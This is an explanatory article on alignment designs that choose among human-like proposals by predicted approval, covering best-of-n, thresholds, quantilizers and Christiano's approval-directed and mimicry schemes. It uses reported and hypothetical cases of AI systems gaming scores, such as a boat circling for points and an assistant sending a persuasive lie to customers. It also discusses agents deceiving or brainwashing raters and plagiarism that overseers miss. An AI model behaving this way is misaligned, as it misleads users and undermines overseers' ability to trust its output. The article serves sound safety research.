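# Selecting Among Human-Like Proposals by Predicted Approval: Best-of-n, Thresholds and Quantilizers

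## What does it mean to select among human-like proposals by approval?

Selecting among human-like proposals by predicted approval is a way for an AI system to choose what to do. A model trained on human behaviour generates several things a person might do in the situation. A second model predicts how highly a person would rate each proposal, and a fixed rule uses those predictions to choose the one the system carries out. For example, a chatbot might draft sixteen replies and send the one with the highest predicted rating.

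The overseer is the person or group whose judgement the system should follow. The imitation policy is the model that suggests actions, and the base distribution is the set of probabilities with which it suggests each one. The approval score is the predicted rating of an action. It only estimates the action's true value, which is how good the action really is. A hidden cost is any harm that the score leaves out.

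### Imitation alone and approval alone

Without the second model, the system is a pure imitator that predicts what its user would do and does that. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, one of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's essays on AI control, calls such a system a "copycat". Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". An accurate copycat will not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the same reasoning to human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would then accept extinction. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of any human, which training strongly discourages.

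*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that because people reach many of their decisions by planning, a flexible model that learns to copy those decisions should also learn something like planning. A planner inside the model might then pursue its own ends. Cohen and Hutter consider one version of this worry, in which a component that directs the model's attention towards accurate predictions concludes that controlling humanity would improve its predictions. They reply that the component's actions would never have had a visible effect outside the computation, so the simplest model of those actions is one in which they affect nothing else. A component with that model would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

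That reply concerns highly skilled imitators. Imperfect ones can go wrong in a more mundane way, which Arbital illustrates with a robot learning to stack blocks. The human teacher stacks them in about three seconds on 95% of trials and knocks them over on the rest. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the human does. Because the human never stacks the blocks that slowly, the robot that best matches the human by several natural measures of similarity is one that knocks them over every time.

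Small errors can also build up. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through a standard analysis in which an imitator disagrees with its teacher on a fraction ε of steps, measured in situations the teacher would reach. Over L steps of its own, the imitator's total loss can grow as fast as εL², because one slip leads to unfamiliar situations where further slips are more likely. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, not a theorem about them. Even flawless imitation is only as good as the people it copies. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that good demonstrations are expensive, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

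That last point favours the opposite design, which drops imitation and keeps only the ratings. The agent described in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action after hours of thought, perhaps with help from assistants and powerful computers, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because the agent predicts these ratings, the overseer does not have to give them in real time, so one person can direct many agents and get better decisions from them than he would have made on the spot.

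The design is limited because an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer. An approval-directed chess player, for example, makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, whether or not they are. A more serious problem is that the overseer may overrate an action because he does not understand it, and a search for the highest rating is likely to find that action. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists similar failures with simpler scores. An agent in a boat-racing game maximized its points by going round in a small circle to hit one boost, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures that evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over. Programmers wrote those scores by hand, but a predicted rating is also a stand-in for what somebody wants and can fail in the same way.

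### Proposer, evaluator and selection rule

In the hybrid, a proposer draws candidate actions from the base distribution, an evaluator gives each one an approval score, and a selection rule uses the scores to choose one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call this "sample-and-evaluate" access and measure its efficiency by the number of candidates drawn. The system can only carry out actions that the proposer suggests, which is supposed to make it safe but also limits its capability. The limit depends on coverage, the probability that the base distribution gives to good actions. If one candidate in a thousand is good, the system needs a thousand draws on average to see one.

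For language models the evaluator is usually a reward model. Its builders show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fit scores r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

A lead of two points therefore means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a hundred to every score changes none of the predictions. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that a model fitted this way can rank answers without indicating whether even the top one is acceptable. They address this by letting the people who supply the comparisons reject every answer, which gives the scale a meaningful zero.

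Best-of-n, one of the three selection rules that matter most here, draws n candidates independently and takes the one with the highest score. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

Threshold acceptance draws candidates one at a time and takes the first whose score passes a fixed threshold. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) applies this to each step of a model's reasoning. It caps the number of attempts and uses the highest-scoring candidate if none passes.

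A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by score, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced quantilizers, and MIRI's *New paper* describes them as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

Calling a current language model's proposals "human-like" needs some care. The model first learns to predict text from the internet, most of it written by people, and at that stage it is fairly close to an imitation policy. Developers then train it further, and much of this later training does not imitate people. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward from a reward model or from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a program. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025,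 took about 147,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the model underneath it. Lambert reports that this share has grown a great deal since.

Developers also train models on text written by other models. The preference data for SmolLM 3, a small open model, paired answers from a large Qwen model with worse answers from a tiny one, and no person wrote either. Today's proposers are therefore human-like to varying degrees, and a safety argument that starts from "a person might have done this" is weaker when the proposer is less human-like.

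### Measuring how far selection moves behaviour

Every selection rule takes the base distribution and produces a new one. Write π₀(a) for the probability of action a before selection and π(a) for its probability afterwards. The density ratio is

w(a) = π(a) / π₀(a),

or in words, how many times likelier the action has become. A ratio of 1 means no change, and an action that selection never picks has a ratio of 0.

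*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for best-of-n, the ratio w of a candidate's probability after selection to its probability before depends only on where the candidate ranks. Let F be the share of the base distribution that scores lower than the candidate. When there are no ties and no single candidate carries much probability, the paper's formula simplifies to w = n·F^(n−1). With n = 100, a candidate that beats 99% of the others becomes about 37 times likelier, while a middling one is almost never selected. No candidate can become more than 100 times likelier. The quantilizer has a similar cap, 1/q, and its guarantees depend on it.

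The density ratio belongs to a single action. To describe a whole distribution with one number, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π₀(a) ), summed over all actions.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the actions the system actually chooses, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and infinite if the system ever does something the base distribution rules out. The block-stacking robot that always fails has a divergence of ln 20, about 3 nats, from its teacher. A robot that sometimes stacks slowly, which its teacher never does, has an infinite divergence, so a designer who minimized KL divergence would choose the one that always fails. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence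 from the reward. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

Both quantities measure selection pressure relative to a starting distribution. Suppose reinforcement learning makes a reply 50 times as likely as it was in human text, and best-of-n then makes it 10 times as likely again. The reply is now 500 times as likely as it was in human text, and a cap on the best-of-n step would not limit the increase from reinforcement learning.

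### A customer writes in

One small example will serve for the whole subject. An assistant has to answer a customer, and its imitation policy produces three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Base probability | Approval score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 5 |
| Excellent | 9.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Persuasive lie | 0.1% | 10 | −100 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is meant to be realistic. People sometimes lie to customers, so an accurate imitation of them gives lies a small probability. The lie reads better than the truth, so it gets the highest score.

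Under pure imitation the expected true value is

0.9 × 5 + 0.099 × 8 + 0.001 × (−100) = 4.5 + 0.792 − 0.1 ≈ 5.19.

The assistant is mediocre, and one in a thousand of its replies is a seriously harmful lie. Pure score maximization sends the lie every time, giving a true value of −100. The lie's density ratio is 1,000, and the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The expected hidden cost also grows 1,000-fold, from 0.11 to 110.

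The evaluator that causes this problem is excellent by ordinary standards. Sriraman and Block judge an evaluator by how often it misorders two random draws from the proposer. This one does so only when exactly one of the two is a lie, which happens about 0.2% of the time. Developers usually have typical replies to test on, and a test on those would barely reveal the problem.

An assistant that always sent the excellent reply would score 8, the best available, with a density ratio of only about 10 on the excellent replies, or 2.3 nats. An assistant that imitates 99% of the time and deliberately lies the other 1% has a KL divergence under 0.02 nats, yet its expected value drops to 4.14, below plain imitation. Whether the result is good therefore depends heavily on which replies gain probability, not just on how much probability moves.

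As selection pressure rises, value might climb from 5.19 towards 8 before falling to −100, or it might only fall. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* takes the pessimistic view of one selection rule, holding that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. When Schweisthal and colleagues applied best-of-n to school mathematics problems, the score kept rising with n, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell.

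Both can happen in the customer example. Excellent replies can become only about ten times more likely before they make up every reply, while the lie can become a thousand times more likely. Even if selection removed every ordinary reply, the assistant would do worse than plain imitation once lies made up more than 2.6% of its replies, which is 26 times their original share.

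## How did early alignment proposals combine imitation with approval?

Most of the early proposals came from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control and from MIRI, within a two-year period. Christiano posted *Approval directed agents* on 1 December 2014. In September 2015 he suggested a way to get some of the benefits of both imitation and optimization, and Jessica Taylor described quantilizers the same month. MIRI put imitation, approval and restrained optimization on its research agenda in July 2016.

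### Rating actions instead of outcomes

Christiano's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that takes whichever action it expects its overseer, Hugh, to rate highest after long thought. His *Abstract approval-direction*, from November 2015, expresses this as choosing the action a that maximizes V(a), the extent to which the operator would consider a good "upon reflection". A fully formal version would also have to define the operator and the reflection.

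Christiano proposed Arthur as an alternative to goal-directed agents, which search for whatever actions bring about a chosen outcome. He thought Arthur would be safer, partly because Hugh only has to judge the next action, whereas someone who rates outcomes for a very capable agent may have to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Hugh's mistakes should also do less damage. If he is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will act half-heartedly, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has approved of actions that hide the problem. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the mistake, because Hugh would correct it if he found out. Early design errors need not be permanent, since Arthur can change its reasoning, or even its overseer, whenever the current overseer approves.

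In *Act based agents*, Christiano groups approval-directed agents with imitators because both seem robust to certain errors. Even a system with a very vague understanding of people could guess that the user would neither kill themselves nor approve of being killed. This robustness helps prevent crude catastrophes more than it helps prevent the persuasive lie in the customer-service example, which scores 10 because the score is a prediction of a hasty rating. Christiano's Hugh has hours to think and could check the facts, so he would probably rate the lie very low. Much of the design's safety therefore depends on how careful the imagined rating is and how well Arthur predicts it.

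The rating scale also affects which action Arthur chooses. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and also thinks Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano proposes that ratings reflect the stakes. If Hugh gave 0.995 for staying put when the bridge was sound, Arthur would stay. The comparisons used to fit most reward models can cause the same problem. Raters who know whether the bridge held will prefer driving across in 99 cases out of 100, so its fitted score will be higher by ln 99, or about 4.6 points.

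Arthur might also pursue goals internally while working out what Hugh would say. Christiano suggested applying the same rule to Arthur's internal decisions, so that Arthur performs a calculation only because Hugh would rate that step highly. Such an agent would not search for actions that Hugh overrates, because Hugh would not approve of the search. A best-of-n sampler lacks this protection because it picks the proposal with the highest score, whatever the reason for that score. Christiano thought the most important question for follow-up research was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent agent without goal-directed parts.

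### When the copy cannot match the original

*Against mimicry* probably came out shortly before *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) date to 19 September 2015 in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists the two essays consecutively in that order, and the second is an attempt to get around the obstacle raised in the first.

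*Against mimicry*, also on Arbital, starts with objections to imitation that Christiano thinks designers can answer. A person is never literally in the AI's situation, but can operate the AI by remote control and so produce outputs in the same format. If the person is bad at the task, another AI system can help with the demonstration. Christiano takes seriously the objection about the block-stacking robot, which needs ten seconds for a job that the person does in three.

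The robot imitates the person best by always failing, as a guessing game shows. A judge watches one attempt by each and guesses which is which. The person stacks the blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and fails the rest. The robot takes ten seconds when it succeeds, so the judge can be wrong only when both piles collapse. If the robot always fails, this happens on 5% of trials, and the judge guesses wrong on half of those, or 2.5% overall. If the robot succeeds 95% of the time and fails the rest, the judge is wrong on about 0.1% of trials. If the robot always succeeds, the judge is never wrong.

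The robot gets no credit for coming close to the 95% of the person's behaviour that it cannot reproduce, so all its credit comes from the other 5%, which is the person's failures. This can happen because the robot's arm is too weak. It can also happen when the robot could physically do what the person does, but its model is too small or has too little data to learn it. For example, a language model that cannot follow an expert's proof may still learn to copy the expert's confident tone.

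So there is no guarantee that an imperfect imitator "never does anything you wouldn't do", and Christiano points out that its designer shouldn't want one, because the best this robot can do is stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. One solution is to measure similarity so that a slow success counts as closer to a fast success than a collapse does. Such a measure is easy to define for blocks, but nobody has one as reliable for essays or business plans.

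Christiano's fallback was maximization. The system could infer what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, or it could use approval to correct its imitation by maximizing a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He considered this sensible but still wanted to avoid some of the dangers of maximizing anything.

### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* starts from the observation that maximizing approval seems most appropriate when the AI is too weak to fool its overseer, and imitation when it is strong enough to copy him. But a real system may be strong in some respects and weak in others, so it might be able to manipulate a person without being able to imitate one.

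Christiano's solution is for the person, Hugh, to do the task in a way that the AI, Arthur, can copy. He adapts generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces fakes while another learns to tell them from real examples. Hugh provides the real examples, Arthur produces the fakes, and a second AI system, Eva, tries to tell them apart. Unlike the fixed set of examples in a standard network of this kind, Hugh can change what he does.

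| Player | Behaviour | Wins when |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh, the overseer | Always completes the task | Eva takes his output for Arthur's |
| Arthur, the AI system | Tries to pass for Hugh | Eva takes its output for Hugh's |
| Eva, the evaluator | Labels outputs "Hugh" or "Arthur" | The label is correct |

Arthur gets no separate reward for completing the task. But Hugh always completes it, and Christiano assumes that Eva can learn to recognize success, so she can identify Arthur from a failed attempt. The game continues until Eva cannot tell the other two apart, Hugh cannot complete the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur cannot look like Hugh.

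In the block-stacking example, Eva might begin by labelling every three-second stack "Hugh". When Hugh finds this out, he slows down to ten seconds. Before, Arthur's best strategy was to fail. Now it is to stack the blocks slowly every time, so Eva can do no better than chance.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a similar case in a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI player cannot learn to do. Eva learns that anyone who collects a star is human, and the AI player then tries to collect stars at the expense of points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano proposes that the human look at what Eva has learned and stop collecting stars. He presents this as an addition to a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which also alternates between learning to recognize the expert and training a system to pass as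 the expert. Their version assumes that the system can always learn to pass.

Hugh can adapt only if he understands how Eva distinguishes him from Arthur. He might learn this by trial and error, or Eva's designers might make Eva transparent or train it to explain its judgements. Christiano expects that Hugh will often need AI assistants to adapt. In a game, for instance, Hugh might control his character through an assistant that carries out instructions such as "move to point X", so that the character's route looks less distinctively human.

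### What the two can both do

Christiano says this training can teach Arthur to do whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. For a given task, Eva tries to sort every successful method into two sets, H and A, so that Hugh cannot learn any method in A and Arthur cannot learn any method in H. The intersection can do the task, relative to Eva, if Eva cannot learn to sort the methods this way.

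The definition follows from what must be true when training fails. Suppose Arthur never learns the task. Hugh always completes it and Eva can recognize success, so she can tell them apart. Her labels divide the successful methods into "Hugh" methods and "Arthur" methods. If Hugh could use an "Arthur" method, or Arthur a "Hugh" method, one of them would switch and training would continue. Training therefore fails only when neither can use the other's methods.

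The block-stacking example passes this test because both players can stack slowly. Whichever set Eva puts slow stacking in, one of them can cross over. But if Hugh could move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Eva could put walking in H and crawling in A, and neither could cross over. The intersection of their abilities would include no way to move, even though each of them can move. Christiano therefore needed a further process to build from the intersection up to Arthur's full ability, and he was less confident that it would work than he was about the equivalent process for approval-directed agents.

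### Judging resemblance instead of quality

Running the full game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time. In Christiano's version for everyday use, Arthur proposes an action and usually carries it out. Occasionally, at random or because another system suspects an error, the process pauses before Arthur acts. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's proposal, consults Eva's model, and produces his own action. Eva then sees both actions and guesses which is which. Arthur gains a point if the guess is wrong and loses one if it is right. Because Arthur chooses each action as if this check would happen, a few checks can govern many decisions.

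Best-of-n also has a proposer and an evaluator, but its evaluator predicts how good people will think a candidate is, whereas Eva judges only whether the action looks like Hugh's. Any concern for quality comes from Hugh, who has to complete the task, and nothing in the process searches for effects on the outside world. A lie cannot score better with Eva by being more persuasive than anything Hugh would write. Hugh also keeps adapting to what Arthur can do, unlike the people whose behaviour trained an ordinary proposer.

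As a safeguard, Christiano adds a rule that rejects any action Eva thinks Arthur probably produced. This limits the density ratio, which is Arthur's probability of producing an action divided by Hugh's. If Eva sees equal numbers of outputs from Hugh and Arthur and judges them as accurately as possible, she assigns a probability of w / (1 + w) that Arthur produced an action with density ratio w. A lie that Hugh would tell once in a thousand replies and Arthur would tell every time gets a probability of 99.9%. Rejecting everything above 90% blocks any action that Arthur is more than nine times as likely as Hugh to produce.

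A real Eva would struggle to estimate the probability of things Hugh rarely does. Taylor and colleagues warn of a more basic failure, in which the evaluator understands grammar but not content. A system trained against it would learn to write grammatical answers, whether or not they were correct. Christiano also mentions evidence from adversarial networks that the two models need to stay roughly equal in strength.

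### Taylor's distribution and MIRI's agenda

Taylor's post of 28 September 2015, published nine days after Christiano's essay, is the earliest listed on *Quantilization*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong. In her design, as MIRI explains, the base distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them, and a utility function ranks those actions. Because the candidates come from imitation, the system is unlikely to behave bizarrely, though its behaviour can still differ from a person's. Suppose a system has to reduce cancer rates, and its utility function doesn't account for the possibility of giving people some other terminal illness to achieve this. A maximizer might do that, but a quantilizer is less likely to because people almost never do.

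Taylor's ranking can use any utility function. Ranking by an overseer's predicted approval combines imitation with approval, but it does not solve the block-stacking problem. Candidates drawn from the person's own behaviour are either fast stacks, which the robot cannot perform, or failures, and those drawn from the robot's closest imitation are all failures. Neither set includes a slow stack. Hugh's trick of slowing down would add slow stacks to the candidates, so Christiano's proposal could help produce a better base distribution for Taylor's.

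MIRI announced a new agenda on 27 July 2016 and said it would spend about half of its research time on it. The agenda treats imitation, informed oversight and "mild optimization" as separate research topics. Taylor and colleagues suggest that an imitating system could aim to do what a trusted person would have done after some thought. They warn that a careless definition of this aim might encourage the system to perform brain surgery on the person to find out what they would have done. They also doubt that imitation will scale easily. To copy an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

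Taylor and colleagues explain why even a clever overseer may give bad ratings. A system that writes novels can plagiarize an existing one and disguise the wording, and even a much more intelligent overseer may miss this, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Christiano had suggested that the system also produce a report to help the overseer judge the action, such as a list of the works the novel draws on. Taylor and colleagues did not know what such a report should contain when nobody has foreseen the type of misconduct.

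Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without trying harder than necessary. Telling a system to stop at "good enough" does not guarantee this. If the goal is a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would qualify. Quantilizers seem more promising, but they need a base distribution where a random action from the top 1% is likely to solve the task and a random action from the whole distribution is safe. For hard tasks, it may be difficult to find a distribution that meets both conditions.

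### Byrnes's reassessment

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) tries to separate the idea of approval-directed agents from the methods that Christiano later proposed for building them. Those methods, known as Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), repeatedly train new models on the work of people assisted by earlier models. Byrnes does not expect IDA to work very well, but he thinks the original idea may have merit.

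He explains its appeal with an argument from the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximize the rating it will eventually receive has a reason to deceive or brainwash the person rating it. An approval-directed agent judges each plan by what the overseer thinks of it now. A plan to brainwash the overseer then gets a low rating, because he has not been brainwashed yet.

Byrnes, following Demski, sees two obstacles. The first is that Hugh cannot personally judge the billions or trillions of plans that an advanced system might consider, many of them in terms he could not interpret. A learned model has to predict his judgments, and its predictions may differ from what the real Hugh would think, as when the approval score in the customer-service example gives the lie a 10. The second is that the model is limited to what Hugh knows. If the system is inventing futuristic nanotechnology,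 its best plan may involve concepts that mean nothing to him. Drawing proposals from an imitation policy should reduce this second problem, since a person is more likely to understand what another person might have suggested, but it also excludes the most unfamiliar plans.

Byrnes offers human pride as evidence that the approach can work in a capable mind. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him, but he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, so he is inclined to drop it. Byrnes concedes that other motives might outweigh this and does not claim to know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

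One commenter replied that people may face the same limit. The smartest of them might prefer mathematics to philosophy or long-term strategy because mathematical work is easier for others to judge. If so, humans are not proof that the problem can be solved. Byrnes answered that he meant only that a physicist can take pride in qualities he admires in Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom ever evaluated string theory. The commenter then asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes said that he had no plan for alignment and was studying how such motives work in people, much as the Wright brothers learned from birds without copying them. The commenter's question remains open, and it applies equally to a reward model that nobody checks against new human judgements.

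Another reply suggested that an AI system might come to care about the approval of other AI systems instead of people. The same commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explaining its plans until the simulated overseer understands them. An unfamiliar concept must have come from somewhere, so the AI could break it down into simpler ones, and the overseer should reject the plan if the AI could not. This might let Hugh judge a wider range of plans. But if the system picks whichever explanation the simulated Hugh finds most convincing, it can pick a persuasive but false one, just as it picked the persuasive lie.

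## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A quantilizer's selection provably multiplies the expected hidden harm by no more than a fixed factor, even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor published the proof in *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper in AAAI's workshop collection *AI, Ethics, and Society*. The proof covers a single decision and assumes the system knows the base distribution exactly.

### The cut-off and ties

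To build a q-quantilizer, rank all the actions by score and work down from the top until their combined base probability reaches q. The score at that point is the cut-off. The quantilizer then chooses action a with probability

π(a) = π₀(a) / q, if a scores above the cut-off;
π(a) = a share of whatever probability is left, if a scores exactly at the cut-off;
π(a) = 0, if a scores below it.

At q = 1, a quantilizer is pure imitation. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the imitation policy could propose.

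The middle line is needed because the top q rarely ends exactly between two actions. In the customer-service example, lies and excellent replies together make up the top 10% of the base distribution. With q = 0.2, each becomes five times as likely, so lies rise to 0.5% and excellent replies to 49.5%. Ordinary replies, which all score 5, share the remaining 50%.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Carey, following Taylor's paper, lets the designer put tied actions in any order and cut the list where the total base probability reaches q. The guarantee holds either way, but the behaviour can differ. With q = 0.01, lies make up 10% of the choices and excellent replies the other 90%. If the excellent replies share their portion proportionally, each becomes about nine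 times as likely. If the designer orders them arbitrarily, a few become 100 times as likely and the rest are never chosen. If those few have a flaw that the score misses, they do about eleven times as much damage under the arbitrary order as under proportional sharing.

### Why hidden cost grows at most 1/q-fold

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and suppose it is never negative. The proof takes three lines:

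1. For every action, π(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q.
2. Since c(a) is never negative, π(a)·c(a) ≤ π₀(a)·c(a) / q.
3. Adding this up over all actions, the expected hidden cost under π is at most 1/q times the expected hidden cost under π₀.

The first line follows from the definition. The two sides are equal above the cut-off, and the left side is zero below it. The actions at or above the cut-off have a combined base probability of at least q, so a probability of at most π₀(a) / q for each action at the cut-off is enough to bring the total to 1.

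A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of imitation, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In the customer example, both reach their limits:

| Rule | Share of lies | Expected score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.1% | 5.30 | 0.11 | 5.19 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 8.02 | 1.10 | 6.92 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | 8.20 | 11.00 | −2.80 |
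| Maximizer | 100% | 10.00 | 110.00 | −100.00 |

The 0.1-quantilizer does better than both imitation and maximization. Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 adds 2.7 points of score and one point of hidden cost. Lowering it further to 0.01 adds another 9.9 points of hidden cost but only 0.18 points of score, because excellent replies already fill almost all of the top tenth.

The proof doesn't depend on which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes this as part of the appeal of quantilizers, because a designer can treat a class of actions as safe without trusting any particular action in it. The bound would hold even if an enemy chose the harmful actions after studying the quantilizer, as long as the average harm from imitation stayed the same.

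The bound also applies to probabilities. Let c(a) be 1 for actions that cause some disaster and 0 for all others. If a person would cause the disaster in one decision out of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer causes it in at most one out of 10,000. But the bound limits only the average, and a terrible action does as much harm when the system chooses it as when a person does.

A system told to find a good enough plan might build a maximizer and delegate the task to it, since that is an effective way to get good results. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing control to a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution. Under the cap, if people would build a maximizer once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten million. However, *Embedded Agency* cautions that quantilization seems unlikely to "tile", meaning that a quantilizer may have no reason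 to make its successors quantilizers too.

### The highest score the cap allows

By Taylor's optimality theorem, no other rule that keeps every density ratio below 1/q gets a higher expected score than the q-quantilizer.

If each action a can receive at most π₀(a) / q of probability, the designer maximizes the expected score by giving the highest-scoring action as much as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This is exactly what a quantilizer does. Any other distribution gives probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its cap, so moving some of that probability to the better action would raise the expected score.

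The cap is necessary if the limit on expected hidden harm is to hold for every possible pattern of harm. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely, and that action were the only harmful one, the expected hidden harm would rise by more than a factor of 1/q. Among rules that respect the cap, quantilizing gets the highest expected score.

This explains why a quantilizer keeps its highest-scoring actions, even though they look the most suspicious. In the customer-service example, skipping the top 0.1% of the distribution and choosing from the next 10% would remove every lie and raise the true value from the quantilizer's 6.92 to 7.97. But the designer would have to know that the harm was at the top. If he knew only that imitation had an average hidden harm of 0.11, the harm could just as well be among the excellent replies. Skipping the top would then lower the expected score from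 8.02 to 7.97 without improving the worst case. It helps only when there is evidence that the score becomes less reliable as it rises.

### Why a penalty for being unlike people is not enough

A designer might instead look for the single best action and subtract a penalty for actions that people rarely take. For example, the system could choose the action that maximizes

s(a) + λ·ln π₀(a),

where s(a) is the score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, this gives 4.9 to an ordinary reply, 5.7 to an excellent one and 3.1 to a lie. The system sends an excellent reply every time, for a true value of 8, which no quantilizer matches.

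That success depends on counting all the excellent replies as one action, but a real assistant has to choose a particular wording. Suppose there are ten million possible wordings, all equally likely: nine million ordinary, 990,000 excellent and 10,000 dishonest. The penalty is now the same for every wording, so it doesn't affect the choice. The system picks one of the lies, however large λ is, and that wording becomes ten million times as likely as before. The quantilizer's behaviour doesn't change, because lies still make up 0.1% of the base distribution.

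Carey proves more generally that if a rule ever takes an action to which the base distribution gives zero probability, there is no limit to how badly it can do, because demonstrations give no information about that action. When actions vary continuously, as with the force a robot applies to a joint, every exact action can have a base probability of zero. Any rule that settles on one of them then has no guarantee, including one that maximizes a weighted sum of score and similarity to people. With a finite list of wordings the loss has a limit, but a factor of ten million is too large for that limit to be useful.

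The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback instead applies to the whole distribution, which encourages the system to keep some variety. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to π₀(a)·e^(s(a)/β). With β = 1 in the customer example, lies make up 4.9% of replies and the expected true value is 1.8. A lie becomes more likely the higher it scores. If it scored 20 instead of 10, it would make up over 99.9% of replies. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so raising the score of a lie that already ranks first doesn't make it more likely.

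### How small should q be?

Suppose the designer knows that imitation has an average hidden cost of at most k. A q-quantilizer's expected true value is then at least

(expected score of the quantilizer) − k / q.

Lowering q raises the expected score but also raises k / q. In the customer example with k = 0.11, q = 0.1 gives the best guarantee. The same q is best for any k between 0.002 and 0.302, so the designer does not need to know k precisely. When k is above 0.302, imitation has the best guarantee. If doing nothing is worth zero and even the best guarantee is negative, the system should do nothing.

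Still, k is hard to measure, because it is the average of a cost that the score misses. An auditor could estimate it by carefully checking a random sample of the imitation policy's replies. But if one reply in a thousand is a lie, an auditor who checks a thousand has a 37% chance of finding none, and might then estimate k as zero. Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes setting q from a generalization bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a learned score can perform on new cases than on its training cases. q should be larger when the score is less reliable.

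The *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, asks what a designer must not know for quantilizing to make sense. A system with well-calibrated beliefs about true value should maximize expected true value. An evaluator with such beliefs would know how likely each reply was to be a lie and would lower its score accordingly. Quantilizing makes sense for a designer who can limit the score's average error but has no trustworthy estimate of where the errors are.

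To think about the choice of q, the researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a graph that plots each action's score against its hidden cost. In the hopeful case, most actions have modest scores and low costs, a smaller group has better scores and still low costs, and a tiny group has the best scores and enormous costs. Quantilizing can then work if q suits the graph. If q is too large, mediocre actions outnumber the good ones, and if it is too small, nearly everything the system picks is harmful. The customer example follows this pattern, with a true value of 5.4 at q = 0.5 and a peak of 6.9 at q = 0.1, before falling below the value of imitation once q is under about 0.04.

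Armstrong also describes a graph on which only costly actions have high scores. No value of q helps in that case, which he takes as evidence that the score itself is terrible. A designer can see the scores but not the hidden costs, and so may not be able to tell the two graphs apart.

Armstrong considers choosing from the actions whose scores come within some percentage of the maximum, instead of from a fixed fraction of the base distribution. This is less likely to include mediocre actions but more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the customer example, the replies within 10% of the top score are all lies. The change also removes the cap on density ratios, since the actions near the maximum could make up only a billionth of the base distribution.

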